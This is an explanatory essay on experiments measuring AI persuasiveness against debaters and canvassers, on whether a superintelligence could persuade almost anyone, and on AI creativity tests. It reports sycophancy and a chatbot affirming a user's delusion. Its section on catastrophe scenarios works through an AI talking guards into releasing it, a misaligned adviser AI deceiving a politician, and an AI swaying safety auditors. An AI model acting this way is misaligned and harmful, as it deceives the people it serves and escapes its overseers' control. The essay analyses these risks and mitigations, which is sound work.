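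Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told a 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Presumably a model that makes many claims starts to run out of true ones. The errors themselves didn't seem to help. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

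In the *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The AI moved support by two or three points on average. Among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the shift was 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in earlier elections (AEI, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

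The effect was over ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject people had probably thought about much less than they had about Trump. The size of an effect depends heavily on the subject, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

The evidence on whether conversation helps is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study is much larger, which is a reason to give it more weight here, but the two studies also used different issues and countries.

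### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with human experts. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, so they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

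The table shows the human persuaders in the first three experiments.

| Group | Persuaders | Who they were and how they prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary users of Prolific, a website for paid research participants |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, who held about five practice conversations each |
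| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Elite debaters who then used a coaching tool |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations, who got the issues a week in advance |

The experts had good reason to try hard because they could earn cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers were also paid £140 an hour. The debaters could choose their issues and research them beforehand. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments.

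The first three experiments covered ten UK policy questions. Each participant typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to use the information strategy that had done best in the *Science* study.

In the main analysis, which pools these experiments, AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the elite debaters. The gap was 6.0 points when counting only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and AI moved them 5.9 points more. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI in their experiment.

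An average can hide one exceptional person, so the researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, which makes a raw average very noisy, so the researchers used a statistical model that pulls each estimate towards the group's average. No human exceeded the AI on these estimates. Three of the 318 raw estimates were nominally above the AI's, but that is fewer than chance alone would produce.

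The model's estimates also suggest that human persuaders within a group hardly differ in skill. Their true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so even someone better than 97% of the group would be only about 1.4 points above its average. AI was much more persuasive than these people, so their similar skill didn't mean they were close to the limit of what persuasion can do. AlphaFold similarly surpassed protein researchers who had all been stuck at about the same level.

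### What happened at human speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Over six messages, the AI wrote about 1,760 words and the debater about 320. The AI may have won because it used words better or because it used over five times as many.

To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. They made it wait about as long as a debater before each reply, and they asked it for messages of about 51 words, the debaters' average when the researchers set the limit. Language models are bad at writing to an exact length, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If E is the average they wanted, p the share of the conversations already collected and M the average length so far, the next day's target was

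(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

For example, if half the conversations were finished and the AI had averaged 61 words, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. The AI's final averages were 55 words and 92 seconds, which matched the debaters overall, though not message by message.

The slower AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI, and the coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI. The estimated difference between the slower AI and the debaters rounds to 0.0 points. By the test of equal speed and output, the AI's persuasive ability showed no difference in kind from the debaters'.

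With the limits in place, people rated the AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points, and it seemed more human than before. The limits therefore affected the information it gave more than its warmth.

The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the total number of claims, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The relationship between total claims and persuasion is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims is associated with roughly the same gain.

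Finally, the researchers tested whether AI was still more persuasive than humans who made the same number of claims, using a statistical model that included both the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. At equal numbers of claims, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the analysis excluded the slowed-down AI and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included. Neither difference was clearly different from zero, though the first result is consistent with an AI advantage of up to three points.

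These results suggest that the AI's advantage came from throughput, the amount of information a persuader delivers in a given time. If it had come from a better sense of which argument would move a particular person, that skill should still have helped when the AI could write only 55 words. In most of their conversations, the humans said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. The AI still led by 6.0 points in those conversations, so the humans did not lose simply because they neglected these more personal approaches.

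A tie with coached world-class debaters is still remarkable, and it may understate how persuasive AI can be in 55 words. The slowed-down AI kept its instructions to rely on information, which had worked in long messages, and nobody looked for the best strategy for short ones.

Nobody tested the reverse either, by helping humans match the AI's output. The experiment prevented people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A team of debaters with a file of prepared paragraphs might have come closer to the AI's 294 words at a time. The limits on length and delay were also imposed together, so the result can't show which mattered more.

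It is also unclear why claims persuade. Each one might add a little, people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. If the last explanation is right, an AI that could identify that argument in advance would need only one claim, but identifying it would be a different skill from the one these systems showed.

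People responded to evidence more than to rhetorical tricks. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, calls persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness". That is only partly right, because people were poor at judging the evidence. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

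### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasion could lead people to give away money, which a change of attitude does not require. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

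Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

This experiment didn't test a slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether the AI would still lead at human speed. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven psychological mechanisms the researchers asked about. The largest gap was in helping people form a concrete plan to give. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but the AI could still have been better at something other than supplying facts.

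*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that throughput explains the donations. The researchers asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

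The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not also win the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies won the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

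With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed, and all eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. Still, the two effects could plausibly differ because getting a supporter to act takes a different approach from convincing an opponent. The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and won signatures mostly among people who already had.

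These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, and many donors are glad they made it. Nobody has run the same contest with a person's savings or vote at stake.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their four experiments to answer the same questions again, and 2,782 people from the first three did so, after a median of ten months.

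Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researcher, so some people had apparently changed their minds.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people from the fourth experiment another £1. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser donated detectably more than the control group. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and it can't show what repeated conversations would do. Someone who talks to the same AI every day might hear the argument again before the first effect fades.

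### Outside the experiment

The participants in these studies had agreed to talk and earned about £12 an hour. Outside a study, most people would end the conversation well before 14 minutes. A message that moves a million people by two points can matter more than one that moves a thousand people by 14.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor may be more convincing than any debater because the listener already trusts them. Distrust can also make an AI less convincing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

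Hackenburg and colleagues held all their contests in writing, which suits an AI whose main advantage is how much it can write. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. An AI that spoke aloud could not go much faster than that and still be understood, so it would lose much of its lead in words. A human speaker could also use their face, voice and reputation. These may help less than one would expect, since experiments have found only small benefits from video over text in political messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues held no spoken or face-to-face contests.

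## Whether a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone of anything

Superpersuasion is a hypothetical ability to get almost anyone to believe or do almost anything through communication alone. Current AI systems are far from it, since they beat expert debaters and canvassers by only about four to six points on a 100-point scale. The definition excludes persuaders who also pay, threaten or drug people, because those methods require less skill with words. Charles Manson is often cited as an extreme persuader, but a commenter on the LessWrong forum essay *slightly super persuasion will do* points out that he controlled his followers partly with drugs and power games.

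In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a related ability, social manipulation, as one of six "superpowers" he thinks an AI might use to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* summarises the others as the AI improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation includes modelling people's minds as well as rhetoric. An AI could use it to recruit supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade a government to adopt some policy.

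According to the same summary, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The book sets that condition for self-improvement, technology and the economy, but for social manipulation it compares the AI with its rivals and with the people it wants to influence. Both standards are relative, so an AI could be better at persuasion than all the world's advertisers, diplomats and preachers together and still fail to persuade most of the people it talked to. If two AIs were equally good at persuasion, neither would have Bostrom's superpower, because he says only one agent at a time can have it.

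The case for expecting superpersuasion from a superintelligence rests on four premises:

1. Human minds have regularities that a persuader can exploit.
2. A superintelligence could model a particular person well enough to predict how they would respond to different messages.
3. For almost every person and almost every belief or action, there are words that would work, and a superintelligence could find them.
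4. The person could not recognise what was happening and resist it.

### Whether the right words exist

The first premise is true, since advertising works. But a regularity that moves the average listener by ten points is much weaker than one that could persuade almost anyone of anything. The third premise includes the extra assumption that the right words exist. If nothing anyone could say would make a particular mother abandon her child, a superintelligence couldn't persuade her to do it either.

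The success of gifted human persuaders is some evidence that words that would persuade a given person often exist. No salesman, politician or cult leader succeeds with everybody, but most people may be susceptible to at least one such persuader. A machine that could imitate whichever persuader suited the listener would persuade more people than any single human can. This evidence is limited, however, because human persuaders chose their own causes and many of their followers were already looking for something to join.

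Persuasion also depends on who is speaking. Another example in the comments on the LessWrong essay is Daryl Davis, a Black musician who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, some of whom then left it. A machine could write everything Davis said, but much of the effect must have come from hearing it from a Black man who kept turning up.

A different commenter suggests that a machine could find the right words by simulating the listener accurately, trying thousands of arguments on the simulation, and using the best one on the real person. Researchers attack image-recognition programs in a similar way, making tiny changes to a picture of a panda until the program classifies it as a gibbon. But they can run the program as often as they like, and it keeps no record of failed attempts, whereas a person remembers them and may become suspicious after the second. So the simulation would have to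 be very good before the persuader said anything to the real person.

The experiments came closest to this with a reward model that chose among candidate replies, but it hardly improved leading commercial systems. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since it would presumably have a far better model of the listener. But it does show that nobody has yet found an easy way to use predictions about listeners to produce large effects.

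Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. A campaign that could do that with every voter would win most referendums. But about half of the opponents did not change sides, even though the debaters had chosen the policies they could argue for most persuasively.

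### How people resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If listening to others had usually harmed the listener, he reasons, humans would have evolved to stop listening, so they must have ways of telling good information from bad. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider how competent the speaker is and whether the speaker has something to gain. Mercier thinks these checks make people more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one.

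People's defenses against persuasion evolved for dealing with other humans and may work badly against a machine that knows more than the listener about every subject. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who heard less accurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard more accurate ones. Knowing the subject helped a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

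Mercier would probably reply that people check claims more carefully when a mistake would harm them, and that a mistaken opinion about a policy does them no harm. In 2016 many Americans believed that senior Democrats were running a child abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington, but only one of them went there with a rifle to free the children he thought were held there. The others presumably held the belief in some weaker sense, since few people who were certain of it would have done so little. A superpersuader would have to produce beliefs that people act on.

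Knowing that the speaker is an AI might also protect people. The participants in these experiments weren't told, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label identifies the writer but gives the reader no reason to suspect its motives. Such suspicion does seem to help, since people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased became harder to persuade.

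People who knew they were facing a superpersuader could go further and stop treating the feeling of being convinced as evidence. Some people already do this with timeshare salesmen, by deciding before the presentation that they won't sign anything that day. This works against any argument because they don't have to find the flaw in it, but it also means they turn down good offers.

People can also end the conversation, as most do when they get an unwanted sales call. Outside a study, they would hear from the other side too, perhaps from an equally persuasive AI. That could cancel much of the advantage, although Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it would give power to the companies that build the models, which could decide what positions the models argue for.

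### Whether more information would be enough

If AI persuades by supplying a large number of claims, one might expect a superintelligence to persuade almost anyone by supplying many more. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Going from the slowed-down AI's 12 claims per conversation to the ordinary AI's 37 added 4.2 points. If the relationship stays logarithmic, each further multiplication by 37/12 adds another 4.2. To add another 20 points, the AI would need

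37 × (37/12)<sup>20/4.2</sup> ≈ 7,900 claims

At the AI's usual rate of about 48 words per claim, that is about 375,000 words, or four ordinary novels. Reading this single conversation at 240 words a minute would take 26 hours.

The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, because no group of conversations averaged close to that many claims. Just rounding 4.2 to 4 raises the answer from 7,900 to about 10,300. The two versions of the AI also differed in the length and speed of their messages, so the number of claims may not have caused the whole difference. But most of these uncertainties make persuasion look harder, since listeners get tired and the best arguments usually come first. Even if somebody read all four novels, the total effect would be only about 34 points. That would leave many firm opponents unconvinced, so a superpersuader would need some other mechanism.

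### Knowing someone well

An obvious way a superintelligence might become more persuasive is by tailoring its arguments to each person. Personalisation added very little in the *Science* study, but the researchers gave the model far less information than a company could find in years of someone's messages. A friend who knows that you are worried about your mother's care, and that you always come round after a night's sleep, has a different sort of knowledge from what a questionnaire collects. Perhaps a superintelligence could use such knowledge better than a friend can.

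Long relationships with chatbots might matter more, because they allow repetition. Suppose that one conversation moves someone by 13 points, that 40% of the effect remains after a month, and that the AI repeats the conversation every month with the same success. The total effect then approaches 13 / (1 − 0.4), or about 22 points. With daily conversations and the same rate of forgetting, the formula gives more than 400 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible, so the hundredth conversation can't be as effective as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and the answer could change this part of the argument considerably.

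People become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon restored it for paying customers. A commenter on the LessWrong essay imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, whose admirers introduce it to politicians and discredit its critics, perhaps without being asked. The commenter adds that the people such a campaign would need most, such as engineers and security experts, seem unusually resistant to such attachment.

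### An adviser who controls the information

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman's pitch. It describes a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right about nearly everything. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff, who also relies on the AI, has noticed that the human adviser is often absent. A think tank's report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents' emails complain about the issue he said to ignore. The politician asks for the evidence on the other side, and the AI supplies the weakest it can find. All of these sources depend on the same AI, but the politician has no particular reason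 to suspect it.

Many coordinated voices can persuade people without clever arguments. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was the same length as another. When a group of actors unanimously gave the wrong answer, people went along with them in about 37% of trials. A single ally who answered correctly cut the group's influence to about a quarter of what it had been. An AI that controlled most of what the politician saw might therefore still fail if one honest person got through.

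The essay argues that a human adviser or a second AI might not protect a politician from a persuasive AI. The AI would decide which emails the politician read and could summarise the objections unfairly. A human adviser who objected in person would have one argument against the AI's dozens. Politicians who distrusted such a capable assistant would work more slowly than their rivals and might lose to them. A second AI could expose the first, but only if it had the motive and opportunity to do so, and no reason to cooperate with the first instead. The essay suggests precautions such as placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can check each other and preventing copies of an AI across a government from sharing a large memory.

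This is a more plausible route to great influence than eloquence, and it would need only ordinary skill with words. But a human chief of staff who controlled everything a minister read could do much the same, as courtiers have done to kings for centuries. An AI's advantage would be scale, since it could do this to thousands of officials at once. The route also depends on trust and access, which people can withhold. The essay predicts that such an AI would get most people to do something "slightly crazy" but probably could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, which would fall well short of superpersuasion.

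### Persuasion that nobody intended

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman worries that AI models could "accidentally take over the world". He says that if everyone talks to the same model while it keeps learning from them, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. He finds this scarier than the two cases he says most people who think about AI safety imagine, a bad person using AI or an AI that takes over deliberately. His interviewer, Tyler Cowen, replies that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

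Both could be right, because a small effect can matter when so many people use the same model. Suppose half of a country's voters consult one chatbot, and it leads one in 50 of them to switch from one party to the other. Then 1% of all voters change sides, which moves the gap between the parties by two points and can decide a close election. The other 49 in every 50 users would correctly say the chatbot hadn't changed their vote.

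Training can give a model an influence that its developers didn't want. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. The company said one cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of agreement, so the reward made the model agree with them more.

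The most alarming reports are of chatbots encouraging people's delusions. In August 2025 The New York Times described a recruiter near Toronto, with no history of mental illness, who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He asked more than fifty times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept telling him it was. He gave up the belief after a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him it was almost certainly false.

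Altman told Cowen that such cases are "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". He spoke of a few basis points of users who are close to losing their grip on reality. A basis point is one in 10,000. By his figure, about a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT each week, so each basis point would be roughly 80,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them would have developed delusions anyway.

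These cases show that conversation with a machine can change what people believe about the world and themselves, and do them serious harm. But they are poor evidence for superpersuasion, because the effect is rare, as far as anyone knows, and the beliefs are often flattering, such as being a genius or having a historic mission. The recruiter's chatbot told him what he hoped was true. Persuading him of something unwelcome would have been harder. It is also encouraging that one independent source was enough for him to recover, although he had to think of consulting it.

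### Acting against one's own interests

The contests over policies and small donations don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest, because nobody in them had much to lose. A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing it. People earned a bonus for correct quiz answers, while a persuader sometimes tried to steer them to wrong ones. An AI did this more successfully than human persuaders who were paid for succeeding, so the people it tried to mislead earned less. However, the human persuaders were ordinary online participants, and the prediction is about trained persuaders.

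The prediction is also ambiguous about whether deception counts. The people who chose wrong answers in the quiz were trying to earn the bonus, but the AI had misled them about how to do it. Victims of investment fraud likewise hand over their savings because they expect to get richer. If deception of this sort counts, skilled humans already succeed with a minority of their targets, and a machine could probably do better. The prediction is much more likely to hold if it covers only people who know that an act will harm them, and superpersuasion would have to work on those people too.

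A decisive test would compare the best AI with professional fraudsters at talking people out of their savings, but no ethics committee would approve it. In a harmless version, researchers could give participants £50, have trained negotiators and AIs try to talk them into a bad bargain, and return any money they lost. A clear win for the AI would cast serious doubt on the prediction. The first real evidence may instead come from crime, where the lack of a control group would make the AI's effect harder to measure.

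### Persuasion in scenarios of catastrophe

Most scenarios in which an AI takes power require much less than superpersuasion. Suppose an AI is confined to a secure computer with 20 guards, and it has a 5% chance of persuading each of them to help it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one guard helps is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, so the AI could fail with almost all of them and still get out. Yudkowsky reported in 2002 that he had played a confined AI in text conversations and talked volunteers into releasing him, although he never published the transcripts. One of the takeover stories in Bostrom's book requires someone to receive parcels and follow instructions about their contents, and Bostrom notes that people talk gullible strangers into such things every day.

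*slightly super persuasion will do* makes a similar argument about politics. It notes that people like Lenin and Napoleon gained control of countries, so an AI could pick several ambitious humans, advise them all, and concentrate on those who made progress. The AI could also start with the heads of AI companies, who already expect AI to turn out well. A friend of the author objected that there is something like an efficient market for power, because people notice strange events and push back, whereas software can be secure one minute and hacked the next. The author replies that such resistance did not stop the dictators.

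History gives some support to both. Most would-be dictators fail, and those who succeed usually do so during a war or an economic collapse. The author expects AI itself to cause a crisis, for example through unemployment, and notes that an AI could wait for one. But the dictators also had armies and secret police, so their careers don't show how far persuasion alone can go.

An AI might also try to persuade the people who check whether it is safe, a risk that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. This is worrying because auditors have to keep reading what the system writes, and they may know less than it does about the code or the proof they are auditing. It would help if they could rely on automatic tests and formal checks, because arguments can't change the results.

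OpenAI and Google DeepMind have treated persuasion very differently in their safety frameworks, the documents that define which abilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. The highest level for persuasion was close to superpersuasion, describing a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would handle it through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

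By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A model could reach that threshold without having the ability to persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

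The UK AI Security Institute, which supported Hackenburg and colleagues' work, does not allow them to release most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use a record of which conversations changed people's minds to train a more persuasive model.

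## Three kinds of creativity and how AI does at each

Listeners' impatience matters much less in creative work than in persuasion. A persuader has to change a particular person's mind, usually in a single conversation, but the right reader may come across a poem or a proof decades after it was written. AI may be limited in a different way in creative work, because nearly everything it has learned about poems and proofs comes from people.

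In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. A random string of letters doesn't meet this definition because, although new, it has no value. Neither does a correct tax return, which is valuable but not surprising.

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If a twelve-year-old who had never read *Macbeth* compared sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve, Boden would call her creative, although Shakespeare had the idea first. It's harder to give a language model the same credit, because it has almost certainly processed *Macbeth* in training, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it invented a line or partly reproduced it from its training data. The clearest evidence of machine creativity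 therefore comes from results that nobody had produced before.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Early in the twentieth century, physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons circling the nucleus. Boden says such a combination needs an intelligible link between its parts. The link here was that, in both, a light body orbits a heavy one that attracts it.

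Exploration finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules. Johann Sebastian Bach wrote a prelude and fugue in each of the 24 major and minor keys, then wrote a second set about twenty years later. He showed how much a composer could do with the fugue, a form he hadn't invented. According to *Three Types of Creativity*, a chapter by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, Boden believes exploration accounts for 97% of human creativity. Du Sautoy adds that computers excel at it.

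Transformation changes the rules themselves, making previously impossible ideas possible. For two thousand years, geometers assumed that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on that line. In the 1820s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped the assumption and worked out a geometry with infinitely many such parallels. The angles of a triangle in this geometry add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules.

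Some cases are hard to sort this way. In 1572, the Italian mathematician Rafael Bombelli applied a known formula for cubic equations to x<sup>3</sup> = 15x + 4. The formula gave x as the sum of the cube roots of 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121, although by the standards of the time negative numbers had no square roots. Bombelli applied the ordinary rules of arithmetic anyway and found that the two cube roots were 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4, a correct solution. He was exploring, because he only pushed existing rules further than others had. But he was also calculating with numbers that those rules excluded, and mathematicians took more than two centuries to become comfortable with them. His calculation became a transformation partly because of what later generations did with it.

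In 2004, Boden thought that computers could already explore. A program called AARON made line drawings that the Tate exhibited, and another, nicknamed Emmy, composed in the style of Bach and Mozart. She thought combination was much harder, because even a good joke draws on a store of knowledge as rich as a person's, and she didn't expect computers to manage it soon. The best program for combining ideas at the time made puns for eight-year-olds. Language models have since acquired the store of knowledge, but people still can't state their aesthetic values clearly enough for a machine to apply them, which was the other obstacle Boden identified. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) argues that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, but that it doesn't follow that anyone will ever engineer a new Shakespeare.

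### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists often measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. One of the quickest, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the company the word keeps in a huge collection of text, and calculates how similar each of the 45 pairs is. The score is

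100 × (1 − average similarity)

If the average similarity is 0.2, the score is 80. The pair "rosemary" and "prickle" helps the score more than "shoes" and "soccer".

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people. Later studies with far more people were less favorable to AI. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any model.

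Shen and Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, similarly compared 10,000 people on four continents with 200,000 AI answers. Both groups averaged about 79, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), but people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and the machines' only from 70 to 85. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, the study's preprint, reports that people scored higher than AI at the top of the range.

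Bigger models don't seem to be closing this gap. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the test 700 times to each of 35 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores rose with model size, but by less and less. The fitted curve peaks at around 100 billion internal numbers and then falls, but the peak and decline deserve little trust because a curve of this type has to turn down somewhere and the researchers had to estimate the sizes of the commercial models. The researchers also found diminishing returns when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films.

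The word test is a narrow measure of creativity because, as *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out, it mainly captures novelty. The paper compares language models with two uncreative programs, one that draws random words from a dictionary and one that uses knowledge of the task to get a high score. A model that could write and run code could also search directly for the best list, since the scoring formula can rate any list quickly and exactly, but that list would have no value outside the test.

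### Better than average, but more alike

The word lists also show how repetitive a model can be. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in over 90% of the lists from GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model. GPT-4, which scored higher, used "microscope" in 70% of its lists. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. In Shen and Uzzi's data, a random draw of 1,000 words written by people contained 577 different words, compared with 181 for AI.

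This comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets thousands of different people against one model answering repeatedly. A single person who took the test 500 times would probably repeat a few favourites too. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, dealt with this by comparing models with one another. They gave 22 models from 2024 and 102 people three creativity tests, including one that asks for unusual uses of a fork, a hammer or a pair of trousers. Individually, the models did as well as the people or better. But the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even when the researchers kept only one model from each of seven companies. Telling the models to be more creative helped only slightly.

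*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this sameness, put 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, 50 times each. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

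*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. The original study had no human answers for comparison, and many people would also say that time is a river if asked.

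But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models the time question, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Time was among the topics with the least varied answers, out of the twelve they tried. Changing the wording of the request reliably made answers more diverse.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 to 2026, most of them fairly small, on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. The average distance in overall meaning was 0.10 between two answers from the same model, 0.18 between answers from different models, and 0.90 between randomly paired answers to all sorts of requests. So a user who switches to another company's model gets nearly the same content, though in noticeably different words. On most of the measures that changed between 2024 and 2026, individual models became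 more repetitive but differed more from one another.

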